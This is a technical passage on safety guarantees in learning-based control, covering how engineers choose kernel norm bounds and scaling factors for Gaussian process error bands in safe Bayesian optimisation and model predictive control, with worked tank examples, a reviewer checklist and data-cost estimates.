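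### A fixed number instead of the formula

Many implementations simply set β to a small constant. Fiedler and colleagues list several examples: 2 in a 2016 method by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause for tuning quadrotor controllers, 3 in a 2021 robot-learning method by Baumann and co-authors, and 4 in a 2022 paper by Sukhija and co-authors.

Dubied and colleagues also used β = 3 in their 2025 quadrotor simulation, and their only justification is that other implementations do something similar. They took the limits on the slope of the unknown force from the true function, which an engineer with a real quadrotor wouldn't know. They acknowledge that it is hard to find rigorous limits on the norm that aren't too cautious, and they suggest adding a margin to a lower limit estimated from data, but the size of that margin can't be determined from the data.

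These constants are well below what the theorem requires. If λ = R², the noise part of β alone is at least √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 3.03 for δ = 0.01. Setting β to 3 is then too low even if the unknown function is zero everywhere (B = 0), and setting it to 2 is too low for any δ below 0.135. But the formula is conservative, so a narrower band may still contain the function. Experiments can test whether it does, and the most informative ones come from safe Bayesian optimisation.

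### Tuning a controller without trying unsafe settings

Many controllers have a few settings, such as feedback gains, that an engineer tunes on the real machine. Each trial takes time and wears the machine, and a bad setting can break it. Safe Bayesian optimisation automates the tuning. It treats the performance f(a) of a setting a as an unknown function, takes noisy measurements of it by running the machine, and is designed to try only settings whose performance is at least a threshold h.

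The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors published in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Start from at least one setting that the engineer knows is safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all trials so far and compute the error band for f.
3. Accept a new setting as safe if the lower edge of the band at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two settings, is still at least h. Here L is a Lipschitz constant of f.
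4. Among the safe settings, consider those that might be the best and those that might lead to new safe settings. Try the one where the band is widest, then return to step 2.

Suppose h = 0 and L = 2, and the lower edge at the current setting is 0.6. SafeOpt then accepts every setting within a distance of 0.3. If the band is too narrow and the true performance is only 0.2, settings more than 0.1 away may be unsafe. The engineer cannot find a good β by trial and error, because an error would be the accident the method is supposed to prevent.

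### What happened with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band on its own. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. The regression used the same kernel as the functions. With β = 2, the band did not contain the whole function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

The standard deviation across functions was 3,882. This is close to the maximum possible with that average, about 4,450, which would occur only if each function broke the band either always or never. The failures were therefore concentrated on some of the functions. One likely reason is that the measurements covered only 0 to 1, whereas the check covered −2 to 2. Far from the data, the band is β times the kernel's prior standard deviation, so a function that leaves it there does so in every repetition.

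The researchers then ran SafeOpt with 20 trials per run. On one function, it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2. With the valid formula, δ = 0.01 and the true norm, it never did. The table gives results for all 100 functions and includes LoSBO, an algorithm that does not need B for safety. Final performance is how far the final setting got from the threshold towards the best possible value, as a share of the whole distance.

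| Rule for the band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

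The 2,862 unsafe runs are thus the worst case, and the average function was much safer. But a frequentist guarantee has to hold for every function that satisfies the assumptions, so the worst function is the one that matters. In the row for B = 2.5, the average of 0.859 per cent is below the permitted 1 per cent, so a tester who looked only at averages would have approved a limit four times too small. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe.

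Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem either, because it widens the confidence band. In the earlier example with a single measurement, the half-width at the measured point is 0.57 for B = 2, 1.37 for B = 10 and 2.36 for B = 20. The lower edge of the band must be above the threshold before SafeOpt can accept any neighbouring setting, and with a wide band it often isn't. Even with the correct norm, nearly a third of the runs never started, which helps to explain why practitioners prefer β = 2.

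The figures for B = 10 also come from favourable conditions. The regression used the right kernel, and the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent.

### The wrong kernel

The norm depends strongly on the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues list exact values for three Matérn kernels, a family that suits functions less smooth than the squared exponential kernel requires. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7, depending on which of the three is used. The function |x|, which has a kink, has a norm of 1.53 under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the other two.

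The length scale matters just as much. Consider a smooth bump, exp(−x²/(2ℓ₀²)), which has norm 1 under the squared exponential kernel with s = 1 and length scale ℓ₀. If the engineer chooses the length scale ℓ instead, the squared norm becomes

ℓ₀² / (ℓ √(2ℓ₀² − ℓ²)).

| Chosen length scale, as a multiple of ℓ₀ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the bump | 1.89 | 1.23 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.89 | infinite |

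A length scale five times too short less than doubles the norm, but one that is 50 per cent too long makes it infinite, so no bound B is large enough. An engineer who is unsure of the length scale should therefore choose a shorter one, although the band then widens faster between measurements and the controller becomes more conservative.

In the tests by Fiedler and colleagues with Matérn kernels, a length scale four times too long led to safety violations in 12.57 per cent of all SafeOpt runs. When it was five times too short, the search found worse settings. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance when the length scale was right. The researchers suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel. The theorem doesn't cover the test with mismatched kernels, because functions from a Matérn kernel generally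 have an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel.

Engineers often tune the length scale on the same data that they use for the band, usually by choosing the value that makes the measurements most probable. For the two tank readings with their noise, this gives a length scale of about 0.4 instead of 0.2. With B still at 2, the half-width of the band at level 0.5 falls from 0.24 to 0.10, and the largest pump input that the band permits rises from 0.15 to 0.29. But the engineer has learned nothing new about the tank, since two readings cannot show how much g varies between them. The theorem requires a kernel fixed in advance, and Fiedler and colleagues note that guarantees for kernels tuned along the way are emerging only slowly.

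### Relying on a slope limit instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, is the reply of Fiedler and colleagues to the problem of B. Its safety check uses only a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the measurement error. After a trial at setting a with reading y, the algorithm accepts every setting a′ for which

y − E − L |a − a′| ≥ h.

The left side is the lower curve of the Lipschitz envelope for a single measurement, so the true performance at a′ is at least h, whatever kernel the engineer chooses.

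The Gaussian process still determines which of the safe settings to try next. A bad kernel or a small β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so the researchers could safely use β = 2. They have not proved that the search always makes progress, and they suspect it would get stuck on some functions, though they did not encounter any.

They also set E to twice the real noise limit. With the exact limit, LoSBO may try a setting whose true performance is just above the threshold, and noise can then push the measured value below it. The setting would be safe, but an operator who saw that value might trigger an emergency stop.

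Engineers can discuss what a slope limit means. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, and say practitioners have to judge it case by case. If the limit is wrong, the safety argument fails, just as it does with a wrong B. For example, if a reading is 0.6 above the threshold, with E = 0.1 and L = 1, LoSBO accepts settings up to 0.5 away. But if the true slope can reach 2, settings more than 0.25 away may be unsafe. The simulations did not test this risk, because LoSBO received an L calculated from the true function.

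Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope limit and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating a norm. They also describe a system that multiplies its state by a constant at every step. The state dies out if the constant is 0.9999 and grows without limit if it is 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 has shrunk to 0.00005 in the first case and grown to about 22,000 in the second. They use the example to explain why norms can be large near instability, but it is equally a problem for LoSBO. If performance depends on the final deviation, the search could hardly leave its starting point with an L large enough to cover this change.

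For tuning a few settings well inside the stable region, the slope limit is still the better basis for a safety claim, because people who know the machine can check the limit. SafeOpt and LoSBO need a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches the same safe region without a grid.

### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, keep B in the formula but estimate it during the tuning:

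1. Generate q random functions, each a sum of kernel functions with random centres and with coefficients between −c and c. Adjust some of the coefficients so that each function agrees with the measurements up to the noise.
2. Calculate the norm of every random function, which is easy because each is a finite sum.
3. Set B to at least the average of these norms plus D √(ln(2/δ)/(2q)), where D is the difference between the largest and the smallest norm that such a function can have.

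The extra term allows for the error in the average. With 5,000 random functions and δ = 0.1, it is about 1.7 per cent of D, and more random functions would reduce it.

Instead of using B, the method assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least the norm of the true function. Whether this holds depends on c and the number of kernel functions in each sum, both of which the engineer chooses. In one example the sums had 100 terms and c was 1, which gives a typical norm of about √(100/3), or 5.8, before the functions have to agree with any data. The true norm was 1. The method gave a limit of 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. So the data help, but with few measurements the limit depends mainly on the engineer's settings. According to the paper, the assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and c is too small.

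The 2025 method ranks the norms instead of averaging them. It generates 1,000 random functions and uses the same kind of binomial condition as the scenario approach to choose a norm near the 92nd percentile. With 99 per cent confidence, this norm is at least as large as 90 per cent of all norms from the same source. The method replaces B with the assumption that the true norm is one more independent draw from that source. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this imposes a prior on the unknown function and puts them "essentially" in the Bayesian setting.

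Unlike the 2024 paper, the 2025 paper proves that the whole tuning procedure is safe. With the published settings, the probability of a safe run is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent, which is too low for most safety claims. Raising the 0.9 to 0.999 would take at least 6,600 random functions. This requires only more computing time, but the estimate would then depend on the rarest random functions, and it is hardest to argue that those resemble the true function.

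In a test with 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm of two, well within the permitted 10 per cent. On a function with a norm of 5, it found the best setting without a violation. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with B = 1 and did not find the best setting in time with B = 25. But the researchers built the artificial functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the assumption was nearly true by construction.

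Both methods also tuned two feedback gains on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. The 2024 run used 15 measurements and the 2025 run used 30 trials, and neither had a failure. These runs show that the methods are practical, but they provide little evidence about the guarantee's probability, because it applies to a whole run and each paper reports only one.

Anyone who reuses the 2025 method should check its formula for β, because the printed regression uses λ = R² but the printed β belongs to λ = R. With R = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and one measurement at a point where the kernel equals 1, the printed formula gives a noise part of 0.37 instead of 4.29, and a good estimate of B does not correct this error.

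### Extrapolating the norm from noise-free samples

Sometimes the unknown function is slow to compute but easy to sample exactly, as with a model predictive controller that is too slow for the machine. An engineer can calculate its output for thousands of states on a computer, without noise or danger, and then fit a fast approximation. The error bound for that approximation again requires the norm.

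Wenzel and colleagues estimate the true norm from how the lower bound rises as the samples get denser. For Matérn-type kernels, they prove that the gap between the squared lower bound and the squared true norm shrinks like a power of h, the largest distance from any point to its nearest sample. Suppose the squared lower bounds are 16, 18 and 19 for h = 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The increase halves from 2 to 1, and if it keeps halving, the sequence approaches 20, so the estimated norm is √20, or about 4.47. A second algorithm uses the same idea to estimate an upper limit.

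The theory assumes, in place of B, that the function is somewhat smoother than a finite norm requires, but the engineer need not know how much smoother. If the norm is infinite, the lower bounds keep growing, which gives some warning. The theory does not cover the squared exponential kernel.

On test functions of one variable with known norms, the first algorithm was accurate to about 0.1 per cent and the second to about 0.5 per cent. The researchers state that the second always gave an upper limit, but for sin(2πx) under the roughest kernel, their estimate is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. Any reasonable margin would cover the difference. However, the proof concerns ever denser samples, whereas an engineer has a finite number, so the researchers call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic". A narrow feature that falls between the samples would not affect the estimate.

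They also applied the first algorithm to a controller for a chemical reactor and estimated the norm as 45.96. With this value and an approximation built from 50 samples, the error bound held at every point of a 100 × 100 grid. This is encouraging but doesn't confirm the norm, because the simple form of the bound they used can hold even if the estimate is somewhat too low.

For a controller that already exists in software, this is the most convincing of the norm estimates. It does not help directly with an unknown physical system, where measurements are noisy and some states are dangerous. The tests used up to 513 samples for one variable and 6,561 for two, so the method is also limited to functions of few variables.

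| Method | Assumption in place of a known B |
|---|---|
| LoSBO | A known limit on the slope and a hard limit on the noise |
| PACSBO (2024) | Random functions have, on average, at least the true norm |
| Ranked random functions (2025) | The true norm is a draw from the same distribution as the random norms |
| Extrapolation (2026) | Dense noise-free samples, a Matérn-type kernel and some extra smoothness |

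### A procedure for choosing and reporting the constants

1. **Decide whether safety has to depend on B.** If a slope limit and a hard noise limit are easier to defend, use them for the safety check and keep the Gaussian process for performance.
2. **Fix the kernel, the length scale and λ before looking at the data for the band.** Simulations or data from similar machines can guide the choice. If several length scales seem plausible, take the shortest.
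3. **Choose B from a source other than those data.** If a detailed simulation exists, estimate the norm there and add a margin for what the simulation leaves out. Write down the reason for the margin.
4. **Try to refute B.** If the sum of the squared measurement errors is at most Γ², then yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y cannot exceed B² + Γ²/λ. For the tank, the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 6, so the data are compatible with B = 2. They would also be compatible with B = 1, which shows how little a pass proves.
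5. **Calculate β from the formula.** If the design works only with a fixed β of 2 or 3, report it as a design without a guarantee, whatever the tests show.
6. **Repeat the design with other constants.** At level 0.5, the pump may add 0.15 with B = 2, but only 0.07 with B = 4 and nothing with B = 6. Halving the length scale at B = 2 reduces the input to 0.10.
7. **Report the constants with the result.** List the kernel, the length scale, λ, R, B and δ, the source of each, and whether anyone changed it after seeing the data. For an estimated norm, add the settings of the random functions.

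It also helps to state the largest B for which the decision remains safe. For the tank, the engineer could write that adding 0.07 at level 0.5 avoids an overflow with probability at least 0.99 if the norm of g is at most 4 under the stated kernel. Readers who think the norm could exceed 4 can then see that the guarantee depends on that assumption.

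## Checking the remaining assumptions on a real system

Even with every constant well chosen, the guarantee can fail, because it also depends on assumptions about the sensors, the noise, the machine and the program.

### Quantities that nobody records

The learning theorems assume that the unknown function depends only on recorded quantities. Suppose the seepage into the tank also depends on the groundwater, which is not recorded. At level 0.5, the net inflow is 0 in a dry week and 0.2 per minute in a wet one. A hundred readings from a dry week give a band of about ±0.013 around zero, and every plan based on that band is wrong by about 0.2 per minute in a wet week.

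The problem becomes visible when the same level and pump input give results that differ between days by more than sensor noise can explain. The best remedy is to add another sensor. Without one, the engineer can let the learned function also depend on the last few levels and pump inputs, because recent inflow carries information about the groundwater. This needs more data, since each past value adds a variable. The engineer can also treat the hidden effect as a disturbance with a fixed limit, here ±0.1 around 0.1, and accept the wider margin.

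### Errors in the measured state

The theorems allow noise in the measured value of g, but they assume the level at which it was measured is known exactly. In the tank, one sensor supplies both the level and the value of g. If the sensor's error at minute t is ν(t), the calculated inflow contains the error ν(t+1) − ν(t), and the next one contains ν(t+2) − ν(t+1). Both errors include ν(t+1), with opposite signs, so the earlier error partly predicts the later one. The sub-Gaussian condition excludes this, because it requires each error to have mean zero given everything before it.

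A band for noise with a hard limit avoids the problem. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.02 and the slope of g is at most 2, a calculated inflow differs from g at the recorded level by at most

0.02 + 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.08.

The kernel bound and the Lipschitz envelope are both valid with this limit, no matter how the errors depend on each other. But the limit, 0.08, is four times the one in the earlier examples, so the band is much wider.

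The sensor error also affects control. The pump in the tube example corrects the level it measures, so an error of 0.02 enters the real level every minute. The tube then settles at 0.12 instead of 0.08.

In continuous time, engineers usually calculate the rate of change from two successive readings. If the sensor error is at most 0.001 and the readings are 0.01 seconds apart, the calculated rate can be wrong by 0.2. Taking the readings 0.1 seconds apart reduces this error to 0.02, but the longer interval adds an error of up to 0.05 if the true rate changes by up to 1 per second. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (Dai, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) allows noise in the calculated rate but neglects noise in the state, which it leaves for future work.

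### Outliers and shared errors

Averaging many readings narrows the band because independent errors cancel. Suppose instead that all the inflow readings in a session have the same offset of 0.02. After 100 readings at one level, the tank's band has a half-width of 0.013 but is centred 0.02 from the truth, so it does not contain g.

Plotting the prediction errors in time order can reveal an error shared across readings, because it produces long runs with the same sign. Outliers show up as isolated large errors. With normal noise, an error above four standard deviations occurs about once in 16,000 readings, so three of them in 1,000 readings would be strong evidence of heavier tails.

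Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive bands for such cases. They keep the approximation part and the noise part separate. The noise part is a factor times the size of the noise and the length of the weight vector w(x), plus a margin for the gaps in a grid. A finer grid reduces the margin but increases the factor. For one fixed data set and δ = 0.01, their formulas give these factors:

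| What is known about the noise | One point | 1,000 grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with known constant | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Only a limit on the variance | 14 | 447 |

A band for the whole function is therefore rarely usable when the engineer has only a variance limit. The engineer can either settle for a guarantee at one point at a time or replace readings beyond a cut-off with zero. The second option also requires a limit on the size of the function.

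If the noise is correlated, the method needs the correlations or an upper limit on them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, 100 readings at one level are only about as informative as nine independent ones.

Despite its additional generality, the new band was narrower than the band from the determinant formula in every bounded-noise setting that Teutsch and colleagues simulated. But their proofs assume that the measured points are fixed in advance, so, unlike the determinant formula, they do not cover a controller that learns while running.

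Sets of distributions depend on a similar assumption, that the records come from the true distribution. Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering*, point out that the distribution of a system's state changes over time and that a running controller receives only one sample from it at each instant. The formula for the radius then cannot be used. Their method needs no samples, but it requires known limits on the size and slope of the unknown functions.

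### Machines that change

Old data become wrong when a pump wears or a robot picks up a heavier load, but Gaussian process regression keeps using them. Suppose an engineer takes 100 readings at level 0.5 while g is 0.1. A pipe then cracks, g rises to 0.3, and the engineer takes another 100 readings at the same level. The regression averages all 200 and returns a band from 0.191 to 0.209, which contains neither the old value nor the new one.

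The design of some algorithms makes this worse. The method of Baumann and colleagues intersects successive bands so that its set of safe settings can never shrink. A setting that wear has made unsafe therefore stays in the set.

Learning during operation helps only if it is fast enough. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), an existing adaptive safety controller violated its limits in physical experiments in wind when the dynamics changed drastically. The paper's own controller kept the system much safer, although in one setting its prediction did not closely match the measured model error until 35 seconds into the run. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) describes a "learning delay", in which a neural network adapted slowly at the start of a run and the early part of the path could violate the safety limit.

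Hard-limit methods can allow for changes in the function over time if the engineer knows how fast it can change. For example, if g changes by at most 0.01 per day, the error limit on a reading rises from 0.02 to 0.12 after ten days. The engineer can also discard the old data and start again, assigning each restart a share of the total failure probability.

### Wrong physics, unsafe starts and incomplete limits

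A learned correction can compensate for an error in the known equations only if it uses every variable the error depends on. Suppose the pump delivers 20 per cent more water than the engineer believes. If the pump ran at 0.1 during all measurements, the learned inflow is 0.02 too high, but the predictions at that setting are still correct. At a setting of 0.4, the water rises 0.06 more than predicted. Measuring at several pump settings reveals the error, because the calculated inflow changes with the setting.

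*Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) shows how much a wrong equation can matter. The paper simulates a wheel that moves by shifting an internal mass. In tests drawn from the uncertainty the designs were built for, a learned design broke its limits in 7.2 per cent of missions, and a robust design did so in 0.7 per cent in one variant of the test. Both designs brake according to tables that assume a particular law for how the wheel's speed responds to the mass. When the simulation used a different law, in which a constant shift keeps changing the speed, both designs broke their limits in at least 99 per cent of missions.

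Many methods also need safe initial settings. Baumann and colleagues suggest finding them in a simulation, but if the simulation is wrong, the first trial on the real machine may cause an accident. The engineer can limit the damage by starting at low speed, with a light load and a person at the emergency stop.

Switching everything off is not always safe. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a system passively safe if it stays within its limits with zero input. A stationary robot arm usually meets this definition, but a robot moving towards a wall doesn't, and neither does the tank if water can seep in.

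In Kim's simulations, a safety condition that ignored speed kept the robot's predicted position clear of obstacles 0.02 seconds ahead. At 5 metres per second the robot covers 0.1 metres in that time, but it needs 2.5 metres to stop. It collided in 87% to 93% of runs, depending on the speed limit, although the solver never reported an infeasible problem. A similar condition led to no collisions for a robot whose commands set its velocity directly. A demonstration on such a robot is therefore weak evidence that the condition will keep a machine with momentum safe.

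With cautious gains, a barrier condition that included speed prevented all collisions, but with gains that allowed a fast approach, it failed in up to 82 per cent of runs. In another simulation, a robot with a barrier filter moved among 20 moving obstacles and still collided in about 10 per cent of 500 runs. According to Kim, this happens because the constraints for several obstacles can conflict and the filter acts only at intervals.

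A proof can also be correct while the safety limit it uses leaves out something people need. If the only limit is the tank's rim, an empty tank counts as safe, even though people may need the water to fight a fire. The engineer cannot add a lower limit until someone who depends on the tank tells them about this need.

### Where the program departs from the theorem

The mathematics may need correcting. For example, Dubied and colleagues take their error band from a 2021 paper and cite a corrected version of it. More often the theorem is right but the program does not follow it, as when SafeOpt programs use a fixed β. Fiedler and colleagues corrected this in Real-β-SafeOpt.

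**Time steps.** Dubied and colleagues' quadrotor theorem holds in continuous time, but their program plans in steps of 0.15 seconds. At the permitted speed of 2 metres per second, the quadrotor travels 30 centimetres in one step. A program that checks the limits only at each step needs an extra margin to keep the quadrotor within them between steps.

**Computing time.** One solver iteration in the learning version took 89 milliseconds on a laptop, and the program allowed up to 50. Only one iteration fits into a time step, and all 50 would take about 4.5 seconds. A real quadrotor would keep moving during that time, whereas a simulation can be paused until the solver finishes.

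Dai and colleagues cite learning methods that take about 40 and 200 milliseconds to compute a prediction, while the robots' controllers act every millisecond. In their setup, the prediction in use is between one and two computation times old. If the computation takes 40 milliseconds, the state changes by up to 1 per second and the slope is 2, the delay adds an error of up to 0.16. They include the delay in their bound on the tracking error.

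A solver stopped early may return a plan that is suboptimal or that violates the tightened limits. Safety doesn't require the best plan, but it does require one that meets the limits, so the program should check each returned plan against them and continue with the last valid plan if the check fails.

**Softened constraints.** The quadrotor program lets the solver violate limits for a penalty, so that its intermediate problems always have a solution. The form of the penalty can determine whether the best plan obeys the limits. Suppose each unit of water in a tank adds 10 to the objective, and exceeding the rim by s incurs a penalty of 100s². The best plan then overfills the tank by 0.05. If the penalty is 20s instead, the best plan has s = 0 whenever a safe plan exists. A final plan with s = 0 satisfies the original limits, so the program should record s at every step.

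**Coarse grids.** If a program evaluates the band only at levels 0.05 apart, g can be up to 0.05 higher between those levels. Baumann and colleagues note that an extension of SafeOpt to continuous settings has no safety guarantee.

**Approximate regression.** Fast approximations change the weights on the measurements, so the standard σ(x) no longer bounds the error. The program can instead calculate the approximation part from the weights w that it really uses:

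B √( k(x, x) − 2 wᵀk(x) + wᵀKw ).

For the two tank readings, using weights of 0.5 instead of 0.546 raises this part from 0.070 to 0.078 at level 0.5. The noise part also has to use the real weights.

### Tests that can refute an assumption

Suppose a supplier claims that at any new point the band contains the true value with probability at least 99 per cent. An engineer takes 200 independent measurements not used in the fit. If the claim is true, about two should fall outside the band. The probability of five or more misses is 5.2 per cent, and of six or more 1.6 per cent. The engineer can therefore reject the claim at the usual 5 per cent level with six misses, and at the 1 per cent level with seven.

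Noise alone can push a reading outside the band, so the engineer first has to widen the band to allow for it. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R, widening the band by 3.9R leaves at most a 0.1 per cent chance that noise alone causes an apparent miss. Six misses still refute the claim at the 5 per cent level.

The test often fails to detect a bad band:

| True miss rate | Chance of six or more misses in 200 |
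|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 5% | 94% |

A band that misses three times as often as claimed still passes 44 per cent of tests. Even a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below 1.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that it is below 1 per cent with the same confidence, the engineer needs 299 measurements without a miss.

If a band is meant to hold everywhere at once with δ = 0.01, a single real miss means that either an assumption is false or an event with a probability of at most 1 per cent has occurred. Noise can also push a reading outside the band, so a reading should count as a miss only if it is outside by more than an allowance. The allowance has to be 4.6R to limit the further risk of a false alarm anywhere in 200 readings to 1 per cent. For the tank's band of −0.13 to 0.35 at level 0.5, only a reading below −0.22 or above 0.44 would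 count as a miss.

Another test is whether successive bands intersect. Dubied and colleagues point out that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intersection contains the true function and so is not empty. In the cracked-pipe example, the band after the first 100 readings runs from 0.087 to 0.113, and it stops overlapping with the updated band after about 14 new readings. Comparing each reading with the old band detects the change sooner here, because the first reading of 0.3 already lies more than nine noise standard deviations outside it.

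The engineer can also repeat the previous section's norm check on B after every reading. Noise in an ordinary reading adds about 1 to yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, while the first reading after the crack adds about 99. A failed check can therefore also mean that the function has changed.

Like conformal margins, all these tests cover only the states the machine has visited. The balancing-wheel paper states that its main test checks whether the controller handles the uncertainty it was designed for, not whether the models are correct. Kim likewise notes that although a collision proves a design invalid, the absence of collisions does not prove it valid.

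### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Does a sensor record every variable on which the unknown function depends? Ask for repeated trials from the same recorded state on different days.
2. How large are the errors in the measured state, and does the band allow for them?
3. Do the prediction errors, plotted in time order, show outliers or long runs with the same sign?
4. How old are the data, and what has changed on the machine since? Ask what makes the program discard data.
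5. Did the tests vary the input as well as the state, including inputs near their limits?
6. Who established that the starting point is safe, and on which machine and with what load?
7. Do the people affected agree that the written limits cover what they need?
8. Does the program use the scaling factor, grid margin and time step from the proof? Ask for a list of every difference.
9. What is the longest computing time on the real hardware, and what does the machine do if the solver is late or finds no plan?
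10. Which test result would have made the designers withdraw the claim, and did they choose it before the test?

The machine also needs a fallback that does not use the learned model, with a trigger that works even if the main program has crashed. For the tank, this could be a float switch that stops the pump and opens a drain. If the pipes allow at most 0.6 of seepage per minute, the drain must carry at least that much. If the drain takes 20 seconds to open, the water can rise by 0.2 before it does, so the switch must trip at level 0.8 or lower. The operator should test the fallback with water before the learned controller first runs, and again after any change to the pump or the pipes.

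## What the guarantee costs in data, caution and computing time

More measurements narrow the error band, which lets the controller be less cautious, but each measurement adds computing time. The amounts of data, caution and computing time required all depend heavily on how many variables the unknown function has.

### Data

An engineer can estimate a function by dividing the range of its variables into small cells and averaging the noisy measurements in each. The average is wrong because the function varies inside the cell, by an amount proportional to the cell's width if the function's slope is bounded, and because some noise survives the averaging. Halving the first error requires cells half as wide, which doubles the number of cells along each variable. Halving the second requires four times as many measurements in each cell. Halving both therefore takes 4 × 4 = 16 times the data with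 two variables and 64 × 4 = 256 times with six.

Smoother functions need less. If the function has s bounded derivatives, the engineer can fit a polynomial in each cell, and the first error shrinks like the cell width to the power s. Balancing the two errors for n measurements of a function of d variables gives a typical error proportional to

n^(−s/(2s + d)).

No method achieves a faster rate for every such function. For a band that holds everywhere at once, the rate is slower by a logarithmic factor. The table gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the typical error.

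| Assumption about the function | One variable | Two variables | Six variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bounded derivative (s = 1) | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| Three bounded derivatives (s = 3) | 5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| A sum of one-variable functions, each with s = 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A known formula with a few unknown constants | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the rows that need less data requires an extra assumption. Assuming greater smoothness rules out kinks, such as the one that a crack in the tank's wall causes. A finite norm under the squared exponential kernel implies derivatives of every order, so the factor eventually approaches 4 for any number of variables, although with many variables this may take more data than anyone has.

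The additive model in the third row rules out interactions. Suppose the tank leaks 0.1 per minute when the water is cold and low, 0.2 when it is cold and high, and 0.2 when it is warm and low. An additive model then predicts a leak of 0.3 for warm, high water. If warmth doubles the leak at every level, the true value is 0.4, and repeating the first three measurements cannot reveal the error.

Known physics can help even when it doesn't supply a complete formula. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) studies regression with a penalty for violating a physical law. If the law agrees with the true function, the error falls at the fast rate that is optimal for independent data instead of the slow nonparametric rate. This holds even for measurements that depend on each other, after an initial period. In *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes as Linear Model Predictive Controller with Constraint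 Satisfaction* (2025), Tebbe, Besginow and Lange-Hegermann build known differential equations into the Gaussian process itself. They prove that planned paths stay within their limits at the points of a discretised grid, so someone still has to check that the equations are right and that the paths stay within the limits between those points.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows how predictions depend on the assumed structure, using the example of a car on wavy ground where one stretch has no measurements. A model built from waves of the right frequency predicts the missing stretch reliably, while the Gaussian process, which lacks that knowledge, widens its uncertainty band there. If the model uses the wrong waves or a badly chosen kernel, the prediction can be both wrong and overconfident. Even a correct formula can take a lot of data to fit,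 because certain linear systems need exponentially many samples in the worst case.

### Caution

A wide band can leave the controller without any permitted plan, or it can keep the controller away from the states where it most needs data. With the two readings from the tank, the Gaussian process band at level 0.8 is so wide that the engineer has to use the norm limit instead, which allows an inflow of 0.4. The water could then reach 1.2 even with the pump off. A controller that plans more than a minute ahead therefore has to avoid level 0.8, so it never takes the measurement that could narrow the band there.

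Safe exploration is meant to resolve this deadlock gradually, by taking measurements near the edge of what the band already permits. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) applies it to a polynomial benchmark and a process with three connected tanks. The controller keeps the state inside a region where it can be held with high probability, and updates the model during operation. Predictions improved and no violations occurred, but the paper leaves hardware tests to future work and suggests several ways to make the method less cautious.

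The most obvious way to reduce caution is to accept a higher failure probability δ, but this has little effect. At level 0.5, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the permitted pump input only from 0.15 to 0.17. One more measurement at that level would increase the permitted input to about 0.28 without any additional risk, if the reading agreed with the prediction.

A shorter horizon is a better trade for many planners because errors have less time to accumulate, but the plan still has to end in a safe state. The car in the planning example needed 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If each plan must end at a standstill, the car can travel at 20 metres per second with a four-second plan but only 10 metres per second with a two-second plan.

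The third option is to use a narrower operating region, where the function may have a smaller norm or a gentler slope. In their tuning method, Tokmak and colleagues place cubes of different sizes around each combination of settings already tried and estimate a separate norm in each cube. They reason that functions tend to be least smooth in unsafe areas, which the algorithm does not need to enter. The cubes also allow a finer grid, which helps when there are many settings. Ten thousand grid points give 100 values per setting with two settings, but fewer than five with six. In simulations with up to eight settings, the method improved every task without a violation, while SafeOpt hardly explored the two largest tasks.

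The proof covers one cube at a time, but a run with three cubes around each of 30 trials uses about 90, so the risks could add up. I would want a joint bound before quoting the published probability for a whole run.

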